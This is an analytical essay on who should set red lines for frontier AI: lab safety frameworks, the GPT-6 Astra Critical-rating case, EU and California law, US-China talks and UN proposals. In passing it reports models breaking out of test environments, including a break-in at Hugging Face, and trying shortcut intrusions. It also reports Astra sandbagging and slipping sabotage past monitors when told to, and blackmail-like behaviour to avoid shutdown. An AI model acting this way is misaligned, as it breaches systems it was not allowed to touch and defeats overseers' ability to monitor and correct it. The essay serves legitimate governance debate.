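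Companies also choose which dangers to set thresholds for. OpenAI tracks a danger only if, among other things, it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025 OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria, so it removed persuasion from its framework and now handles it through other policies. Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Both companies have excellent researchers, and I doubt that better tests would have settled their disagreement, which is partly about which harms matter most.

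Competitors also influence these limits. Under OpenAI's framework, if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI's limit still depends on how its least careful serious rival behaves. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split over the revised framework, with some praising OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

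Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped the commitment in its original 2023 policy to pause training, whatever other companies did, if a model's abilities outran its safeguards. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public risk reports.

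Anthropic may well be right that pausing alone would achieve little. But if so, that is a reason not to let any developer set red lines, because a company that will stop only when its rivals do needs someone else to make them all stop.

### The GPT-6 Astra case

OpenAI's framework has a higher level, "Critical", and Astra was the first model to reach it. A model is Critical for cyber risk if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

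At that level, OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 document set no such standard and gave examples of safeguards only for the lower, High level. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

Shortly before the Astra warning, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. After the warning on 7 August, it paused uses of Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 18 August its largest planned training run was on hold while smaller ones continued, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).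 OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra on 3 September, just under four weeks after the warning.

The evidence for the rating was strong. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of exploit-writing, though it may have seen some of the flaws in training. On a newer internal test, it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

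Whether OpenAI kept its own rule depends on what counts as specifying a standard. OpenAI did not announce a halt to all work on Astra. It could argue that it specified the new controls as it went, so each piece of work could resume once it met them. A stricter reader would expect the company to publish a Critical standard first, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was still rewriting the framework in mid-August. Under the framework, OpenAI's chief executive chooses between these readings, although the board can reverse the decision.

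OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company thought release was safe enough. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated tests with a tempting shortcut, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking functions to selected users.

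A refusal rate of 91.5 percent still lets through about one request in twelve, so much depends on the filters outside the model. Some of those outer defences had become less dependable. In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra, when told to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes get sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI thought the remaining risk acceptable because Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol when nobody told it to misbehave. That may be reasonable, but the framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and gives no figure for what is sufficient.

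The threshold worked well as an alarm, leading to delays and to monitoring that used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI had not designed it as a red line, and it did not work as one, because the company could go ahead once its own leaders approved the safeguards. The Beijing statement prohibits the ability to mount seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously, however good the safeguards, and Astra would very probably have crossed that line.

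OpenAI's internal limits can stop a release, at least for a time. Later in September the company held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

### Laws that hold developers to their own policies

These policies are no longer purely voluntary in Europe and California. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. A code of practice from July 2025 gives developers one way to meet those duties. Independent experts drafted the code, with Bengio among the chairs, and the European Commission approved it.

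Developers who sign the code must write a safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. They must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Public authorities chose which risks to include, a point on which OpenAI and Google DeepMind had differed, but developers define their own tiers for each risk and decide which tiers are acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, they must not carry on as normal and may have to withdraw the model.

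The Commission can challenge a company's choices. From August 2026, the Act lets it fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict or withdraw a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act in another way.

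California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to explain how they set their thresholds. The legislature defined a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. Those minimums are far lower than OpenAI's, which are thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But SB 53 does not set a level of ability at which a developer must stop, and a company may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

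The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A single fine is therefore always less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The penalty's main effect may be to give outsiders a say in what a company's promises mean. California's attorney general could in principle go to court over a phrase like "halt further development", which OpenAI would otherwise interpret for itself.

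### Critics of self-regulation

A company that profits from releasing a model has a conflict of interest in judging whether the model is safe. At OpenAI, the chief executive appoints the safety group, can decide without it and can accept any remaining risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, describes the 2025 version as clearly better than the old one but not "much of a commitment", because it set no standard for how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

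Developers reply that they have a strong incentive to avoid a disaster that would ruin them, and that they increasingly let outsiders check their work. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and monitoring from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This is an improvement, because until that summer OpenAI's monitoring had not covered all the training runs in which models used tools, and few outsiders could have known. The assessors can make it harder for OpenAI to fool itself or the public. But OpenAI invited them, and they have no vote on release under the 2025 framework.

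The sharpest recent criticism was of Anthropic, the developer whose reputation rests most on safety. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the abandoned commitment to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

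Anthropic's explanation from February partly answers this, because leaving a race that would continue anyway might make it more dangerous. But that defence depends on how much safer Anthropic is than the companies that would replace it, and Anthropic is badly placed to judge that impartially.

### Developers who want others to decide

Some developers have long said that they should not have the last word. In the May 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority for superintelligence similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The authority would inspect the most capable systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict deployment. It would exempt models below a set level of ability or computing power. The three also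 wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits for AI systems.

In 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an IAEA-like monitor and a shared international research laboratory. Altman returned to the IAEA comparison at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Under these proposals, developers would give up the power to set and enforce limits but keep much of the technical work. The proposals would also suit established companies in one respect, because rich developers can afford costly inspections more easily than new ones can.

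On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. He warned that large groups of AI agents acting outside anyone's control might seize the internet within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined the call the same day, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

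A commentary from The Conversation, republished by EconoTimes as *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, asked whether this was a safety pause or a strategic retreat. It could be both, since a company may fear its own models and also be tired of an expensive race. The commercial motive doesn't make the danger any less real. For red lines, it matters more whether the companies can hold one another to a slowdown. Any of them could speed up again if it suspected a rival of doing so, and developers outside the group had promised nothing. Competition law also often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so even a sincere pact might need a government's permission.

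## The case for governments, and its limits

A law could hold developers to the slowdown they endorsed in September 2026. It would also bind their rivals, including companies founded later, so no company would fall behind the others by obeying. Scientists and developers cannot impose such a limit, because only a state can make rules for everyone in its territory, including people who object.

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and each of them must then make its own companies comply. An international red line therefore requires both an agreement between governments and a law in each country. States have achieved both for chemical weapons, but most of their binding rules on AI address dangers other than those in the Beijing statement.

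### Prohibitions already in law

The nearest thing to statutory red lines is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It prohibits:

- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways that cause significant harm;
- social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from a personality profile alone;
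- scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases;
- inferring emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer someone's race, politics, religion or sexuality;
- live facial recognition by police in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding kidnap victims.

The maximum fine for breaking the EU AI Act's bans is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to extend the bans to systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

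Almost all of these are limits on use. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test would not have crossed any of them, nor would a model that copied itself or helped someone design a pathogen. The Act deals with those risks through separate duties for general-purpose models, under which developers define their own risk tiers. It also exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes.

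The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign, but China has not signed. Parties to the treaty must keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from private companies, but can choose how. The treaty does not cover national defence, parties need not apply it to national security, and it mostly excludes research on systems not yet in use.

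The treaty lists no prohibitions. Each party must consider whether to ban or suspend uses that it thinks are incompatible with human rights, so different parties could draw different lines. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and it had not reached that number by the start of 2026. Even in force, it would do little about a dangerous model that a company was still developing.

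### Two governments

The United States and China are home to most frontier developers, so an agreement between those two would cover much of the risk. Their one clear agreement on a limit came in Lima in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a joint position, not a treaty. Neither side offered a way to check it, and it is hard to imagine either letting the other inspect its nuclear command systems. The limit was probably easy to accept, since neither leader had much reason to want a machine to make that decision.

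In September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments. A warning channel doesn't set any limits by itself, but it could be a useful start, because governments that report incidents to each other must at least agree on what counts as one. They don't seem to have done so yet. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

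The follow-up took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. American officials had expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, instead highlighted military AI, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

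The agreement Bessent described covers far more than nuclear weapons, but its wording is looser. He spoke of a human "being involved", which could mean an officer who approves every strike or one who only started the system that morning. He did not define "major" either. The Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), reports Xi as saying that AI must always remain under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

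According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump also said the two leaders favoured some minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. After three summits in one year, the two governments had a way to report accidents and a principle about war, but had set no limit on models' capabilities.

### What leaders asked of the UN

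The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose obligations on every member state. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 required all of them to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. In principle, the Council could do the same for AI models that help people make such weapons. France, which held the Council's presidency in September 2026, justified the Council's interest by arguing that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto such a resolution.

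The Council's meeting on 23 September was only a briefing. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risk, and for quick reporting of incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted shared tests, a way for states to verify one another's commitments, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports both sets of proposals.

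Amodei's ban is the closest of these to a red line. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to develop biological weapons by any means, so the ban would add most if it also required governments to control the companies whose models could help develop them. Yoshua Bengio went further and called for licensing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. A company would then need permission before going ahead, whereas now it can go ahead unless someone has a legal reason to stop it.

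The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that the executives were saying "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster". He accepted this and promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

Two days earlier, 22 leaders had published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They represent 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, as well as the European Commission. They ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The institution would respond to a crossed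 threshold by calling a meeting, whereas a red line would require a halt. No American or Chinese leader had signed when the call was published.

The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, was blunter earlier that month. He addressed his call for red lines to the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains, and said that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful". Companies have already seen both behaviours. Stanciuc cites the Hugging Face break-in and evaluations published by more than one lab that found behaviour resembling blackmail. Türk's standard, taken literally, would have stopped some models that companies went on to release, but he can only recommend it.

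On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. António Guterres, who leaves office as secretary-general at the end of December, asked member states to begin discussing a framework with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. He wanted them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The deadline is not binding, and his successor will have to decide how hard to press for it. The summit's own call to action mainly concerns investment in poorer countries' ability to build and test AI.

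Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, made a more concrete proposal. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), she agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said it should be a condition of sale. A small state could legislate for that on its own, although a supplier could refuse the terms. The switch would help if a model malfunctioned inside Barbados, but it wouldn't stop an agent running in another country from attacking a Barbadian bank.

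These calls created no legal duty, but they showed how quickly governments' interest had grown. According to the Center on International Cooperation, AI came up in 128 of 194 statements in the General Assembly's 2026 debate, while only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier.

### What Washington and Beijing would accept

The United States has consistently rejected global governance of AI. At the Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In New Delhi the following February, he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In September 2026, he told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global structures,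 and that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

Kratsios's fullest explanation is in AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that bureaucracy would hold back the benefits of AI, that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts out developing countries, and that central control in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely. His point about established companies is good, but the danger of tyranny depends on how the controls are designed. A global agency that tracked every advanced chip would have worrying power, but a treaty under which each country enforced the same three or four prohibitions at home would need very little central administration.

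The American position allows domestic laws and agreements with other governments, including ones that set red lines, as long as no international body can set or change those lines. Bessent's account of Shenzhen fits this position. But the administration has limited interest even in such laws and agreements. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's stance. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global regulation that could stifle the technology.

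China, by contrast, supports the UN as the main channel for governing AI, as its envoy in Vienna said in Xinhua's *China supports UN as main channel for global AI governance* (2026). Its objection is to groups of countries that write rules for everyone else. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in December 2024 that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI, according to China Daily (2024). In September 2026 he warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology and urged countries to promote open-source models. (A deal between Washington and Beijing would involve the smallest possible number of countries, but that has not stopped China from pursuing one.)

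China's support for the UN as a forum would allow a limit that UN members, including China, negotiate together. It would probably rule out one that Western states drew up and enforced through trade restrictions. Supporting the forum also doesn't commit China to any particular limit, and red lines are hard to apply to open models because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Washington won't accept a UN body with authority over AI, and Beijing won't accept a coalition's rules, so the two governments disagree about the forum before they have discussed the content. That leaves direct agreements between the two, or a UN treaty that each state enforces for itself.

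### Three designs

Researchers have proposed institutions that differ in who has the power to set and change limits. In "International Governance of Civilian AI" (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues suggest an organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies, whose AI regulation met minimum international standards. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could deny those countries advanced chips. Civil aviation works somewhat like this. The UN's aviation agency audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and the United States restricts flights by carriers from countries whose oversight falls short.

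Under this design, states would agree on the standards and could tighten them together, while each government would still police its own developers. That partly answers Kratsios's complaint about centralised control. But the threat to outsiders is only as strong as the members' markets and chip supplies, and China would very likely see the arrangement as a clique.

"International Institutions for Advanced AI" (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, divides the work among four possible bodies. A commission of experts would establish what is known about the risks. A governance organisation would set standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. A third body would spread access to AI, and a fourth would carry out safety research. The experts would advise on limits, but governments would set them through the governance organisation. The UN Scientific Panel now does roughly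 the work proposed for the expert commission, but no body does the work proposed for the governance organisation.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty. The 2025 text, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, includes a numerical limit in the agreement itself. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 computing operations and monitor those above 10^22. It would also track advanced chips, monitor all but small clusters of them, and ban research that could lead to superintelligence or help people evade the rules.

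MIRI's proposed ceiling is a tenth of the 10^25 operations at which the EU only presumes that a model poses systemic risk, so many companies had exceeded it before MIRI proposed it. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure "undue" power-seeking. The ceiling would also have to change, because a fixed one would permit increasingly capable models as developers learn to get more out of each operation. The draft agreement gives a technical body a role in adjusting the thresholds, under the authority of member governments, which would make seats on that body extremely valuable. MIRI's researchers concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. PauseAI, a campaign group, also wants a treaty, which would halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely and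 under democratic control.

### How well the claim holds up

Ministers know far less about frontier models than the people who build them, and Guterres himself said in Bridgetown that governments too often "are playing catch-up". But governments routinely employ experts to make rules about medicines and reactors, which few ministers understand. Britain's government already tests frontier models through its AI Security Institute. A more serious weakness is that an agency can't reliably tell whether a model has crossed a line if it sees the model only when the developer agrees. Legislators can fix that by requiring developers to provide access.

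Governments' slowness is harder to excuse. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the first prohibitions applied almost four years later. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after warning about it. Legislatures can move faster when the harm is obvious. The EU agreed to ban tools for making sexual images of real people about four months after users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced such images in huge numbers, although negotiators could add the ban to a bill already under way. For most frontier risks, waiting until the harm is obvious would be too late, because red lines are meant to prevent it.

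The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, offers a better answer. Expert panels assess the science, and the parties can then speed up the phase-out of chemicals the treaty already covers. If they can't reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries. The decision binds all parties without further ratification. An AI treaty could likewise set fixed prohibitions and let governments update the tests and thresholds on expert advice. The ozone parties had an easier job, though, because manufacturers were developing substitutes for the banned chemicals.

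Some of the governments that would set red lines don't answer to voters. Their signatures may add no legitimacy, but they can still stop the companies they control. The Chinese government, for example, can make a laboratory in Beijing obey a limit on AI whether or not the limit reflects the will of the Chinese people. The danger is that such a government could help write the rules and make them serve censorship or surveillance, which is a reason to keep the list of red lines short and limited to harms that nearly everyone fears.

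Elected governments have a conflict of interest as well. They buy military AI, want their own countries' companies to win, and left defence out of both the AI Act and the Council of Europe treaty. A government setting a red line for its own army is in much the same position as OpenAI setting one for Astra, except that no higher authority can fine the government.

Powerful states can still refuse to accept international red lines. The General Assembly cannot bind the United States by vote, and a treaty without it would not cover most of the leading developers. Other countries have some leverage. Emmanuel Macron argued in a message to the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain access to markets. American developers that sell in Europe already have to obey the AI Act there, regardless of Kratsios's views on global governance. The Netherlands,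 whose prime minister signed the Call for Control, is home to ASML, the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

Using that leverage against Washington would take unusual courage, because ASML's machines contain American components and many of the countries that signed the call rely on the United States for their defence. Market rules also apply only to what a company sells. A developer that kept its most dangerous model in an American data centre for its own research could still cross a red line, even if it lost every foreign customer.
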